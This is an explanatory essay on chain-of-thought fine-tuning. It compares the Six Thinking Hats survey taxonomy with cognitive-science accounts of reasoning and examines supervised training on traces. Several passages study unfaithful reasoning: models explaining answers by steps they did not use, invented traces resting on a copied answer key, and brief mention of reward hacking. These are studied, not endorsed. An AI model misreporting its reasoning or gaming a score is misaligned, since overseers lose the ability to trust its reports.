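# Chain-of-thought fine-tuning compared with human reasoning

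## What chain-of-thought fine-tuning is and what it means to reason like a person

Chain-of-thought fine-tuning further trains a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write out reasoning steps as well as an answer. The text between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers use the technique mostly for mathematics, programming and other tasks that take several steps. *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey of the methods by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), describes the ultimate goal as getting models to reason like humans. That goal can mean several different things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how these models produce text.

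### How a language model writes

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large set of simple units with weighted connections between them. Training adjusts these weights, which are the model's parameters and number in the billions. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the main training task as predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it.

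Writing uses the same ability in a loop. The network takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole output t₁ … tₙ, given a question x, is therefore a product:

P(t₁ … tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

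Each token, once written, becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it. A small problem shows why this matters.

> A shop has 36 red pens and 59 blue pens. It sells 20 pens. How many pens are left?

A model can write the answer alone:

> 75

Or it can write a trace first:

> 36 + 59 = 95. 95 − 20 = 75. The answer is 75.

In the short version, the network has to produce "75" with only the question as input. In the long version, the input already contains "95" when the model writes "75", so only one subtraction remains. Ku and colleagues say that a trace gives the model more information to condition its answer on and lets it do more computation, since every extra token is another run of the network.

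The formula only makes the written 95 available to the network, though. The network could work directly from 36, 59 and 20 without using the 95, and the output would look the same. Much of the research on reasoning traces is about whether models use the steps they write.

### Asking for a trace and training for one

A user can get many models to write a trace by putting an instruction to work step by step, or a few worked examples, in the prompt. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so if the user leaves out the instruction next time, the model may go back to answering just "75". Chain-of-thought fine-tuning changes the parameters, using traces that are either in the training data or written by the model during training. Afterwards, the model writes its steps without being asked.

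The two main methods of chain-of-thought fine-tuning are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts token by token. On the pen problem, it raises the probability of "95" after "36 + 59 =", and so on to the end of the trace. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own outputs, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The score can be as simple as whether the output ends in 75. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning of a student model on traces written by another model, the teacher.

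A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before it answers. In *Towards Reasoning Era*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) credit OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 with starting the current wave of work. They describe these models' long traces as branching into alternatives and returning to earlier steps to correct them, whereas older models' short traces went straight from one step to the next.

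Supervised fine-tuning compares the model's token probabilities with the example, and reinforcement learning in its simplest form checks the last number in the output. Both methods score text, and neither measures the computation inside the network that produces it. So when a fine-tuned model writes steps that look human, we can't tell from the training procedure alone whether it has learned to work through problems that way or only to write that way.

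### Answers, steps and process

"This model reasons like a person" can mean three things, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the model gives the same answers people do, including, more tellingly, the same wrong ones. The second is that its visible steps resemble what a person would write down or say aloud while solving the problem. The third is that the underlying process that produces the model's answer works like the one in a person.

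The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a scheme that helps to distinguish them, and Ku and colleagues apply it to language models. Marr explained information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures the system uses to solve it. The implementation level covers the physical form of those representations and procedures, which is neurons in a brain or units and weights in a network.

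Marr illustrated his three levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it does addition, because addition fits our expectations about shopping (the order of the items shouldn't change the bill). At the algorithmic level, it might store decimal digits and carry from one column to the next, or store binary numbers. At the physical level, it might use gears or chips. A shopper who checks that the total is right learns what the machine computes but almost nothing about how. Marr (1982) held in *Vision* that the computational level is rather independent of the other two, though he did not think the levels fully independent. This is why we can infer little about a process from agreement on answers.

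Cognitive scientists distinguish weak from strong equivalence. In *Mind Body World*, Dawson (2013) calls two systems weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Weak equivalence is easier to achieve because infinitely many algorithms can compute the same input-output function.

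Dawson's example is PARRY, a program from the early 1970s that imitated a paranoid patient in typed conversation by keeping running values for fear, anger and mistrust. Forty psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and did no better than chance at telling the program from the patients. That result is not enough to conclude that the same processes produced PARRY's answers and the patients'.

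Errors are more informative than correct answers because they tend to be undesigned by-products of the procedure. Dawson counts them among the main kinds of evidence about algorithms, along with the relative difficulty of problems and the intermediate steps a system goes through. The evidence from language models' errors is mixed. Ku and colleagues report that models, like people, are more inclined to call an argument valid when they would accept its conclusion anyway. But they also report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A person counting one letter at a time has no reason to do so much worse at 29.

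A mismatch in errors is fairly good evidence that two systems work differently, while a match only narrows down the procedures they might share. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) observe that models solve very hard problems and then fail on simple variants, and they take this to suggest that the mechanisms are fundamentally unlike human ones. This inference needs some care because, as Ku and colleagues point out, a failure may come from the question's wording or the testing method rather than a missing ability.

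Steps seem to offer a way around the problem, and in one classic case they did. In the decades before 1972, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud while solving puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. According to Dawson, one person spent twenty minutes on this puzzle and produced 2,186 words, which Newell and Simon turned into a map of 238 states of knowledge. They then wrote a program of 14 rules that reproduced 75 to 80 percent of that map.

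Newell and Simon knew what their program was doing because they had written its rules, and they compared the person's states with the program's actual working states. Nobody starts with that knowledge of a language model, and its trace is more output. If a model's trace for the pen problem matches a person's line by line, the two have produced the same longer text, which is still only weak equivalence. The match becomes evidence about process if the model used the steps it wrote and the person used the steps they said aloud.

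Evidence about process has to come partly from elsewhere, and for models it can come from their internals. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that Marr's levels have only trivial uses on a trained network unless researchers can interpret its internals. Otherwise the "representations" are just lists of numbers and the "algorithm" is just one run of the network. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical paper, similarly argues that research on human mental procedures has to go together with research on the brain processes that realize them.

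Researchers have managed some of this for addition. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), uses the same sum as the pen problem, 36 + 59. Inside the model, one path computes the rough size of the total while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of adding.

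This example directly illustrates how a model can describe human-looking steps while using an unfamiliar process to reach its answer. However, the model gave its account after answering, so the account could not have helped produce the answer, as a chain-of-thought trace could. Anthropic's researchers also say that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

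Llama 3.1 8B does the sum in yet another way. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the model represents a number as positions on several circles, each giving the remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100, and adds on all the circles in parallel. For 36 + 59, it adds 0 + 1 on the circle for 2, 1 + 4 on the circle for 5 (which wraps around to 0), and 6 + 9 on the circle for 10 (which wraps around to 5). The positions on all the circles together identify 95. Goodfire's researchers tested this by shifting the positions while the model answered a question about months, which changed the month it named accordingly. They acknowledge that the shifts had to be much larger than any that occur naturally in the model.

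So these two networks and a child with a pencil can all get 95, each by a different procedure. People's methods also vary, and many adults would add 36 and 60, then subtract 1.

### Faithfulness, validity and readability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. The text of a trace doesn't show whether it is faithful, so each study measures faithfulness in its own way, and the results mean little unless the reader knows the method. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, looked inside the model for signs of the written steps. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, they found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, represented inside the model. When it had to give the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation for which they could find no internal evidence.

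Chen and colleagues, in their survey of fine-tuning, use the word more narrowly. They call a trace unfaithful when its conclusion differs from the final answer, for example if the steps for the pens arrived at 75 and the model then answered 65. Such a mismatch is a useful warning sign, but a trace can agree with the answer and still have played no part in producing it.

A trace is valid if its steps are correct and follow from one another, whether or not they helped produce the answer. Its readability is how easily a person can follow those steps. A trace can have any one of the three properties without the other two, as some invented traces for the pen problem show.

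- **Faithful only.** Suppose the model forgets to carry, gets 85, subtracts 20 and answers 65, and its trace reads "36.59>85;20>65". This records what happened. The addition is wrong, and most readers would struggle with the notation.
- **Valid only.** Suppose the prompt happens to contain an answer key and the model copies 75 from it. Its trace reads "Mod 9: 0 + 5 − 2 = 3. Mod 11: 3 + 4 − 9 = 9. Total below 99, so 75." The reasoning is sound, since 75 is the only number from 0 to 98 that leaves remainders of 3 and 9 on division by 9 and 11. Few people would follow it at a glance, and none of it produced the answer.
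- **Readable only.** Suppose the model copies 75 again and writes "There are 36 red pens and 59 blue pens, which makes 85. The shop sells 20, so 75 are left." Anyone can follow this. Both sums are wrong, and the answer came from the key.

The readable trace would get full marks from a check on the final answer, which much reinforcement learning uses. A hurried reader would probably also trust that trace most.

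Two questions about chain-of-thought fine-tuning remain, whether the traces it yields resemble human reasoning and whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers have several kinds of evidence. Some classify training methods by the human ways of thinking they are supposed to imitate, and many report benchmark scores. Others run controlled training experiments that change what the traces contain, or compare models with people on the same problems, as Li and colleagues do with transcripts of people thinking aloud. Psychologists have tested how accurately people report their own reasoning, which matters because comparing a model's steps with a person's relies on those reports. Researchers also test models directly by altering a trace or a prompt, or by looking inside the network, to find out what the answer depended on.

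## The Six Thinking Hats classification and research accounts of human reasoning

In their survey, Chen and colleagues sort chain-of-thought fine-tuning methods by the human ways of thinking they are meant to imitate. The six categories come from *Six Thinking Hats*, a 1985 book by Edward de Bono, who taught a technique for running discussions and making decisions. Chen and colleagues describe the survey as "grounded in human reasoning theory". This description matters because labels such as "reflection" and "intuition" suggest that a method gives a model something that people have. De Bono's hats can support that impression only if they describe how people reason.

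### Reflex, thinking and insight models

The scheme has three stages. A reflex model answers a question directly. A thinking model writes a reasoning trace before answering, and supervised fine-tuning is the usual way to turn a reflex model into a thinking model. An insight model is a thinking model with some or all of six further abilities: planning, divergent thinking, intuitive judgment, reflection, unspoken reasoning and fact-finding with tools.

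Chen and colleagues write x for the question, r for the trace, c for a single step of it and y for the final answer. The whole output is o = r ⊕ y, which just means the trace with the answer joined on at the end. In the pen problem, c₁ is "36 + 59 = 95", c₂ is "95 − 20 = 75", and y is 75. If each step is a node in a chain, the first two stages look like this:

> Reflex model: x → y
>
> Thinking model: x → c₁ → c₂ → … → cₙ → y

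The arrows give only the order of writing, and don't tell us that one step caused the next.

A reflex model must assign a high probability to the right answer y given x alone, P(y | x). A thinking model writes a trace r before answering, so the probability of its whole output is P(r | x) × P(y | x, r), the probability of the trace given x times the probability of the answer given both x and the trace.

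Each of the six abilities then does something to the chain. The last column of this table puts the survey's descriptions into arrows.

| Hat | What de Bono asks people to do | Ability in the survey | What happens to the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Define the problem, plan the session, draw the conclusions | Planning | A plan p comes before the steps: x → p → c₁ → … → y |
| Green | Come up with new ideas | Divergent thinking | One question gets several traces: x → r₁, x → r₂, x → r₃ |
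| Red | State feelings and hunches | Intuitive judgment | The model prefers some traces to others that would also do |
| Black | Point out weaknesses | Reflection | A later step checks an earlier one and may replace it: c₁ → c₂ → check → new c₂ |
| Yellow | Look for value and benefits | Unspoken reasoning | Steps disappear from the text: x → c₂ → y, or just x → y |
| White | Give facts and figures | Fact-finding with tools | Text from outside enters: c₁ → search result → c₂ |

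At its most extreme, the yellow chain is x → y, the same as the reflex model's, so a reader could not tell from the output which of the two models wrote it. The difference is supposed to be that the yellow model's network does the work of the missing steps in its internal states.

Most methods in the insight stage use the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the thinking stage, with different traces or rewards. Some don't train the model at all, such as those that sample many traces when a user asks a question and then search among them.

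### De Bono's technique and the tests of it

De Bono thought that people try to do too much at once. According to a management-training exercise also titled *Six Thinking Hats*, he believed that emotions, information, logic, hope, creativity and doubt crowd in together and confuse us. His remedy was to do one kind of thinking at a time. *Six Thinking Hats* (de Bono, 2000), a later edition of the book, explains how this works in a meeting. The leader calls for a hat, everyone thinks in that way for a few minutes (de Bono suggests one minute per person), and then the leader calls for another. Only the leader may change the hat. A session opens and closes with blue, and when a group assesses an idea, yellow should come before black, because people who have seen the benefits are more willing to work on the difficulties.

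Much of the Six Thinking Hats method deals with how people behave in meetings. A Japanese manager who can't politely criticise the boss can offer black hat thinking instead. An executive who hears only objections can accept them as good black hat thinking and ask for yellow hat thinking, which looks for benefits. These are real problems for a group of people with careers and feelings, but a single model working on a maths question has none of them.

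De Bono also says explicitly that the hats aren't labels for what someone has already thought. "The hats indicate the direction in which to think," he writes. So the book prescribes a separation between kinds of thinking that he says ordinary thinking lacks. A model that followed the hats faithfully would imitate his remedy for human reasoning. I think this is the main reason to doubt the survey's description of the hats as a framework that characterises common human thinking modes.

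Researchers have rarely tested whether the Six Thinking Hats technique helps. In *Frameworks for Thinking*, a handbook for teachers, Moseley, Baumfield and colleagues discuss de Bono's tools among the frameworks for productive thinking. An encyclopedia article, *Six Thinking Hats*, quotes them as finding "sparse research evidence" that training with the hats leads to general improvements in thinking.

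In the most informative experiment, reported in *Thinking hats and good men*, Vernon and Hocking (2014) gave 100 volunteers three minutes to restate a problem ("I am in a new city and need dinner") in as many ways as they could. One group first read about the hats, a second read about six question words (who, what, when, where, how and why), and a control group learned no technique. Raters scored the hats group's restatements as more original than the control group's (3.54 against 2.86 on a five-point scale). The hats group also produced slightly more restatements (9.24 against 8.11), but that difference was not statistically significant, and quality didn't differ reliably.

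The group using the six question words averaged 10.34 restatements and an originality score of 3.32, and neither figure differed significantly from the hats group's. So some structure seems to help people find new angles on a problem, but the experiment gives no reason to think the benefit comes from de Bono's particular six-way division.

Two brainstorming experiments in *The effects of the six thinking hats and speed on creativity* tested the hats separately. In the first, each participant read about one hat, then generated ideas alone for 12 minutes. People with the yellow hat had more unique ideas than people with the red hat. In the second, people with the green hat had more than either. Göçmen and Coşkun (2022), in *Do De Bono's green hat and green-red combination increase creativity in brainstorming*, again found that people working alone did better with the green hat than with the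 red, and that pairs with one green and one red hat were more creative than pairs with two red hats. People can evidently follow these instructions, and different instructions yield different ideas.

Doğan, Cebenay and Yaman found a much larger effect in schools. In *Effect of the Use of Six Thinking Hats Technique In Education*, they pooled comparisons with traditional teaching and found that the hats had an average advantage of 1.07 standard deviations in academic achievement. I would put little weight on this number. The article reports 30 studies in one place and 30 results from 8 studies in another, and lessons with the hats also included group work, debate and feedback, any of which could have raised achievement.

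All of these studies test whether telling people to use the hats improves what they produce. To support the hats as a theory of human reasoning, a study would have to show that people who have never heard of them reason in six modes, and none of these studies tests that.

### Accounts that cognitive scientists have tested

Cognitive science has several accounts of reasoning, which cover different parts of the subject and partly compete, but no single agreed theory. Each account predicts which problems people will find hard, how long they will take, or what mistakes they will make.

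Newell and Simon described problem solving as a search through a problem space. The solver looks for a sequence of permitted moves that leads from a starting state to a goal. Planning can mean solving a simplified version of the problem first and using that solution as a guide. Newell and Simon had people think aloud while solving letter puzzles, and tested their account against the order in which people reached each state.

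In dual-process theory, Jonathan Evans, Keith Stanovich, Daniel Kahneman and others distinguish fast, automatic judgments from slow ones that require working memory. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The theory predicts that people will rely more on the quick answer when hurried, and time limits do increase some such errors. But the theory is contested. Wim De Neys and his colleagues have found that people who solve these problems often have the right answer from the start, with no slow correction.

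Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models proposed that people reason by imagining the situations that fit what they know. If the spoon is left of the fork and the fork is left of the knife, only one arrangement fits. If the spoon and the fork are both left of the knife, two arrangements fit, and a careful reasoner has to keep both in mind. The theory predicts more errors as the number of arrangements grows, and experiments have broadly supported this.

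**Bayesian accounts.** These treat reasoning as the revision of beliefs in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis h and data d, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

In words, belief in h after seeing the data is proportional to how well h predicted the data times how plausible h was beforehand. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater applied this approach to a well-known puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people make logically incorrect choices, but Oaksford and Chater showed that these choices make sense as a search for informative evidence if the things the rule mentions are rare. In Marr's terms, such accounts are mainly at the computational level and usually don't specify the steps people take.

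**Metacognition** is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens separated these two parts. A student is monitoring when she notices that she doesn't yet know a word, and she is using control when she studies it for longer. Researchers test monitoring by comparing how confident people say they are with how accurate they are.

With practice, people stop going through the steps of a task, a change called automatization. Gordon Logan studied this with sums such as A + 2 = C. Beginners count through the alphabet, so adding 4 takes them longer than adding 2. After enough practice the difference shrinks, and Logan's explanation was that people remember the answers instead of counting.

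### Where the hats match and where they don't

Planning matches search through a problem space fairly well. A model that writes an outline and then fills it in resembles a person who solves a simplified version of the problem first. But some of the methods that Chen and colleagues place under the blue hat use a separate program for planning, so the model only carries out the plan.

De Bono's own blue hat is closer to metacognition, because it is for planning the thinking itself, including which hats to use. Chen and colleagues come near this distinction in their list of future directions, where they say that current work covers planning for particular tasks but lacks "meta-planning", a general ability to choose how to break up an unfamiliar problem and to change the plan as results come in. They hope to add this ability to the blue hat, and it is roughly what de Bono meant by the term.

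Divergent thinking is closest to the mental models account, since both involve considering more than one possibility. The match can fail, however, as an example in the survey shows. Asked why it rains, a language model may answer that water vapour condenses into raindrops, and on a second try that rain forms when water vapour cools and falls from clouds. Both answers describe the same situation. Chen and colleagues want future models to vary the method, for example by reasoning from an analogy instead of a general rule. Johnson-Laird's theory suggests a stricter measure of divergent thinking, based on how many different situations a language model considers.

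Reflection resembles human metacognition, in which noticing a mistake is called monitoring and going back to fix it is called control. However, the survey's black hat also covers debates between several models and feedback from programs that check proofs or run code. Outside checks can be very useful, but a model that relies on them to find its errors isn't monitoring its own thinking. De Bono's black hat involves looking for risks in a proposal, such as legal problems, which may exist even if the thinker's own reasoning is fine.

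The white hat is the hardest to match to an account of human reasoning. Bayesian accounts come closest because they cover both what evidence to look for and how much to change one's mind. But according to the survey, models commonly choose a tool by comparing the wording of the task with the wording of each tool's description, which involves no estimate of how informative the result would be. De Bono's white hat also keeps information separate from judgment, whereas in a Bayesian account information matters through its effect on belief. Most tools return text, so the future direction Chen and colleagues set for the white hat is to give models access to images, sound and video as well.

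Yellow and red need more stretching than the others.

For de Bono, the yellow hat means optimism about an idea. He says that benefits are usually harder to find than dangers, and he recommends giving people time to think alone under this hat. Chen and colleagues connect optimism to omitted steps by arguing that confident people reflect less and finish sooner. They therefore use the yellow category for methods that shorten traces, skip parts of them, or move the work into latent reasoning, the computation in a model's internal states that never becomes text. Although these methods make a model write less, people with the yellow hat in the brainstorming experiment produced more unique ideas than people with the red hat.

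Automatization fits this category much better than optimism does. One method in the survey gradually removes the written steps during training, similar to how Logan's participants gradually stopped counting. People, however, drop steps as a result of practice, which normally makes them more accurate as well as faster. The model drops steps because the training schedule removes them, and Chen and colleagues report that latent methods are often less accurate than written reasoning. They also warn that skipping steps can break the logic of a trace, that a model may choose short reasoning for a problem that needs long reasoning, and that latent reasoning is hard to control.

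Under de Bono's red hat, people state a feeling briefly and without reasons. The survey's version starts from the plausible idea that people use preferences to choose between options when they lack information. It then includes preferences for short traces, set answer formats and safe content. Dual-process theory is the nearest research account of intuition, but none of these preferences closely resembles a fast, automatic judgment. A rule to put the answer between two markers is a formatting convention, a safety rule is an explicit written principle, and a length limit restricts how much a model may write without specifying how it should judge.

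The reflex model, which answers at once and gives no reasons, is the closest thing in the scheme to intuition, and the survey places it before the hats. The survey uses dual-process theory's language of fast and slow thinking under the yellow hat. It also lists the same methods for controlling length under both the red and yellow hats, which suggests that the distinction between the two is weak.

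The future direction for red makes more sense without the word "intuition". Chen and colleagues point out that a preference for brevity may suit ordinary questions but not law or medicine, where answers need repeated checking. They also worry about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Both problems concern which instructions to give a model and how to enforce them.

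### Human-like reasoning or correct answers

Although Chen and colleagues call human-like reasoning the ultimate goal, the methods they describe mostly aim at correct answers. When a reward depends only on the final answer, a trace that no person would write can still earn full marks. Their results tables report accuracy on mathematics and other benchmarks, along with token counts for some of the yellow-hat methods, but they don't measure how closely a model reasons like a person.

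The two goals conflict wherever people reason badly. A model that reasoned like people on the bat-and-ball problem would often give the wrong answer of 10 cents. That would suit a psychologist simulating people, but a developer building a maths assistant would treat it as a fault. By "like humans", Chen and colleagues presumably mean like a careful, well-informed person who is reasoning well. That is a reasonable goal, but the standard comes from logic, arithmetic and the facts, and has little to do with psychology.

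There are better reasons to want a model's reasoning to resemble a person's. People checking a model's work will find familiar steps easier to follow. A tutor should show steps that the pupil could take, and the survey mentions education and adapting to a user's own reasoning habits as possible uses. In these cases, only the visible steps need to look human. The network can use a different method internally, as Llama does when it adds numbers by representing them on circles, as long as the explanation helps the pupil and the sums are right.

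A more modest version of the premise is that imitating human reasoning might lead to more correct answers, since people are the best example we have of general reasoners. This could well be true of planning or checking, but higher accuracy would not show whether the model's planning works like a person's.

### What the grouping is good for

The scheme seems to work better as a list of the jobs that methods do. Chen and colleagues group debates between models, feedback from a proof checker and training on self-corrected traces because all three find and fix errors. These methods have little in common technically, and a survey organised by training algorithm would separate them. The scheme groups them at Marr's computational level, and a developer whose model makes careless mistakes can use it to compare the options.

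The classification also makes it easy to see conflicts between the hats, which Chen and colleagues call the "clash of caps". Black adds steps to a trace that yellow would remove, blue's systematic planning conflicts with green's exploration, and red follows preferences where white follows facts. A paper about one technique can report a gain without mentioning what got worse elsewhere. Chen and colleagues sensibly call for ways to balance the abilities within a single system. De Bono avoided the clash by having people wear one hat at a time under a leader who decided when to change, but there is no such leader for a model that has to determine on its own when to check and when to stop.

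A classification like this can show that one job has many methods and another has few, or that two jobs conflict. Because it sorts methods only by their purpose, it can't show that a model does any of these jobs the way a person does. Chen and colleagues go further when they conclude that, by emulating these mechanisms, models "progressively approximate human-like thinking". Testing that claim requires predictions that could turn out false. One such prediction, about reflection, comes from metacognition. People tend to check more when they are unsure, so a model that reflects as they do should check hard problems more than easy ones. Chen and colleagues themselves criticize current models for often reflecting exhaustively on simple tasks.

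## Supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning

In the survey, turning a reflex model into a thinking model starts with supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects questions, each with a reasoning trace and an answer, and trains the model to reproduce both when given the question. Chen and colleagues say this lets a model learn "how to think" and not just what to answer, which is a broader claim than the training formula supports.

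### What the training scores

Let x be an example's question and o₁ … oₙ the tokens of its whole output, the trace r followed by the answer y. The loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the cross-entropy:

L = − log P(o₁ | x) − log P(o₂ | x, o₁) − … − log P(oₙ | x, o₁ … oₙ₋₁)

Each term is close to zero if the model gives the example's next token a high probability, and large if it gives it a low one. Training lowers the average of L over all the examples. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, this amounts to raising P(r | x) × P(y | x, r).

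Developers commonly leave the question's tokens out of the loss. *Compress-Distill* (2026), a study of shortened traces, describes this set-up, in which only the tokens of the model's reply count. In the pen problem the reply is "36 + 59 = 95. 95 − 20 = 75. The answer is 75." If every number, word and symbol is one token, that makes 17 scored tokens, and just one of them is the final answer. Here are three of the 17, with invented probabilities:

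| Input, after the question | Token to reproduce | Model's probability | Loss (− ln P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = | 95 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| … 95 − 20 = | 75 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| … The answer is | 75 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The last token is easy to predict because the model can copy the 75 from a few tokens back. The 75 in the second row is harder. The model may or may not use the written 95 to get it, but the loss is 0.22 in both cases if it gives 75 a probability of 0.80. So the loss rewards the model for reproducing the text, whether or not it uses the written steps.

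Training also rewards reproducing this particular text. Someone could correctly start with 59 − 20 = 39 and then add 36, but the loss on this example would penalize that opening. If the example mistakenly had 85 in place of 95, training would raise the probability of 85 in the same way.

A written 95 makes 75 easier to predict, so training may well lead the network to use it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of this in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, an earlier study by the survey's lead author. They trained GPT2-Large, a small and now very old model, to write traces before answers. When it produced an answer, nearly all the tokens with high attention weights, which govern how much the network draws on each earlier token, were in the trace. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what an answer depended on, but this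 is what we'd expect if the model was using its trace.

### Trace first, answer first, or separate tasks

The survey distinguishes three ways to arrange the trace and the answer in training. It calls them pre-thinking, post-thinking and multi-task learning. The probabilities that training raises are:

> Trace first: P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)
>
> Answer first: P(y | x) × P(r | x, y)
>
> Separate tasks: P(r | [reason], x) and P(y | [label], x)

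In the separate-tasks arrangement, a short prefix, [reason] or [label], marks whether the model should write the trace or the label. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this version with a weight λ on the trace loss, so the total loss is L(label) + λ L(rationale).

| | Trace first | Answer first | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the answer can draw on | The question and the written steps | The question | The question |
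| Speed | Slow, since the answer comes last | Fast, since writing can stop at the answer | Fast, since the user can request the answer alone |
| A slip in the trace | Can carry through to the answer | Comes too late to affect the answer | Is in a different output |
| Trace and answer disagree | Sometimes | Less likely, but the trace may defend a wrong answer | More often than with trace first |
| Largest model tested, according to the survey | Over 100 billion parameters | Under 3 billion | Under 3 billion |

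Only the trace-first model has the written 95 available when it answers. The other two have to get from the question to 75 without it, like a reflex model. The traces can help them only by changing their parameters during training. But they are much faster. In the 2024 experiments, GPT2-Large answered at least 50 times faster when it gave the answer first, because it could stop there.

The main weakness of writing the trace first is that errors accumulate. Suppose the model writes 36 + 59 = 85 instead of 95. The 85 is now part of its input, and the natural continuation is 85 − 20 = 65, which is correct subtraction but gives the wrong answer. Training does little to prepare the model for this, because the earlier steps it sees in training always come from the example, not from its own output. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and never revises earlier steps will complete ten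 steps without an error only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The survey treats the ability to correct early errors as a key difference between thinking models and insight models.

A trace-first model can also give an answer that contradicts its trace, which the survey calls unfaithful. This is more common when the trace and the answer are separate tasks, since the model writes them in two runs and neither is part of the input to the other. An answer-first model writes its trace after the answer, so the trace can justify a wrong answer with a false claim. In one of the 2024 examples, the model wrongly decided that Nicole Kidman wouldn't be an ideal choice to play Psylocke, and explained that Psylocke, who is a woman, is a male-dominated character.

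In their 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues count these strained explanations as an advantage, arguing that they increase the loss on questions the model gets wrong and so concentrate training on those questions. The loss was indeed higher on such questions. But their account doesn't fit the formula very well, because in training the trace follows the correct answer from the dataset, so the model isn't justifying a wrong answer of its own. Perhaps hard questions have explanations that are hard to predict.

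In small models, writing the trace first has often been the worst of the three arrangements. Hsieh and colleagues compared it with separate tasks on four datasets, using a model of 220 million parameters. Separate tasks scored higher on all four, by 49.6% to 43.5% where the gap was largest. On two of them, trace-first training did slightly worse than training on answers alone. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested three small models on three sets of commonsense questions, and putting the answer first scored highest in all nine comparisons. GPT-2 scored 63.1% on CommonsenseQA after training on answers alone, 67.2% with the trace first and 70.9% with the answer first. Shuffling the words of the training traces made little difference to the answer-first models, so their gains from the traces can't have come from learning to reason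 step by step.

However, commonsense questions often need only one piece of knowledge, which leaves little for a trace to work out. Arithmetic word problems usually take several steps. In the 2024 study, GPT2-Large did slightly better with the trace first on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems (7.0% against 6.6%), but both versions failed at least 93% of the problems, so the result is weak evidence. The study's selected examples are a little more informative. One question that only the trace-first model got right required identifying the father of the social security system and then working out which institution he was serving in 1907.

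These experiments support the survey's advice to put the answer first for small models on simple tasks, but only weakly support its advice to put the trace first for complex tasks. The survey's limit of under 3 billion parameters for separate tasks is too low, since Hsieh and colleagues, whom it cites for the method, trained models of up to 11 billion.

The 2024 study also tried to get both benefits, by adding a small module that decides for each question whether the model should think or answer first. The idea came from the way people blurt out answers to easy questions and think about hard ones. The module improved accuracy on most of the tasks, but its choices sometimes differed from a person's. It had the model answer "Can food be cooked in the cosmic microwave background?" straight away and think first about "Does ontology require a scalpel?" The study attributes this to the module sorting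 questions by what is hard for the model, which can differ from what is hard for people.

### Where the traces come from

A model trained this way imitates the traces the developer supplies, so their source matters a great deal. The survey describes traces written by human annotators, generated by a stronger model, or constructed by rules.

Human annotators highlighted the words in a text that supported their decision in some datasets, and wrote out an explanation in others. Highlighting is less work, but it shows only which evidence a person points to, not how they got from that evidence to the conclusion. Written explanations do contain steps, and according to the survey, models perform better with them. However, annotators write these explanations for a reader, usually after making up their mind. They will probably leave out the false starts that would turn up in a recording of them thinking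 aloud, so even a model that imitated the explanations perfectly would be imitating how people explain their decisions.

Human traces are expensive, and most developers now use a teacher model instead. They give it a question, perhaps with a few worked examples, and record the trace and answer it writes. Teachers make mistakes, so the usual next step is to filter by answer. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) states the rule as keeping an example only if the teacher's answer A equals the known correct answer A*:

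D(kept) = { (Q, R, A) : A = A* }

Here Q is the question and R is the trace. R appears in the set but not in the condition, so the filter never checks the reasoning. The invented pen-problem trace with two wrong sums and a copied 75 would pass. The filter lets through even more bad reasoning on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a teacher reasons soundly on 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40. About ten of the guesses will be right, so the filter keeps about 70 traces, and about one in seven reached the right option by bad reasoning.

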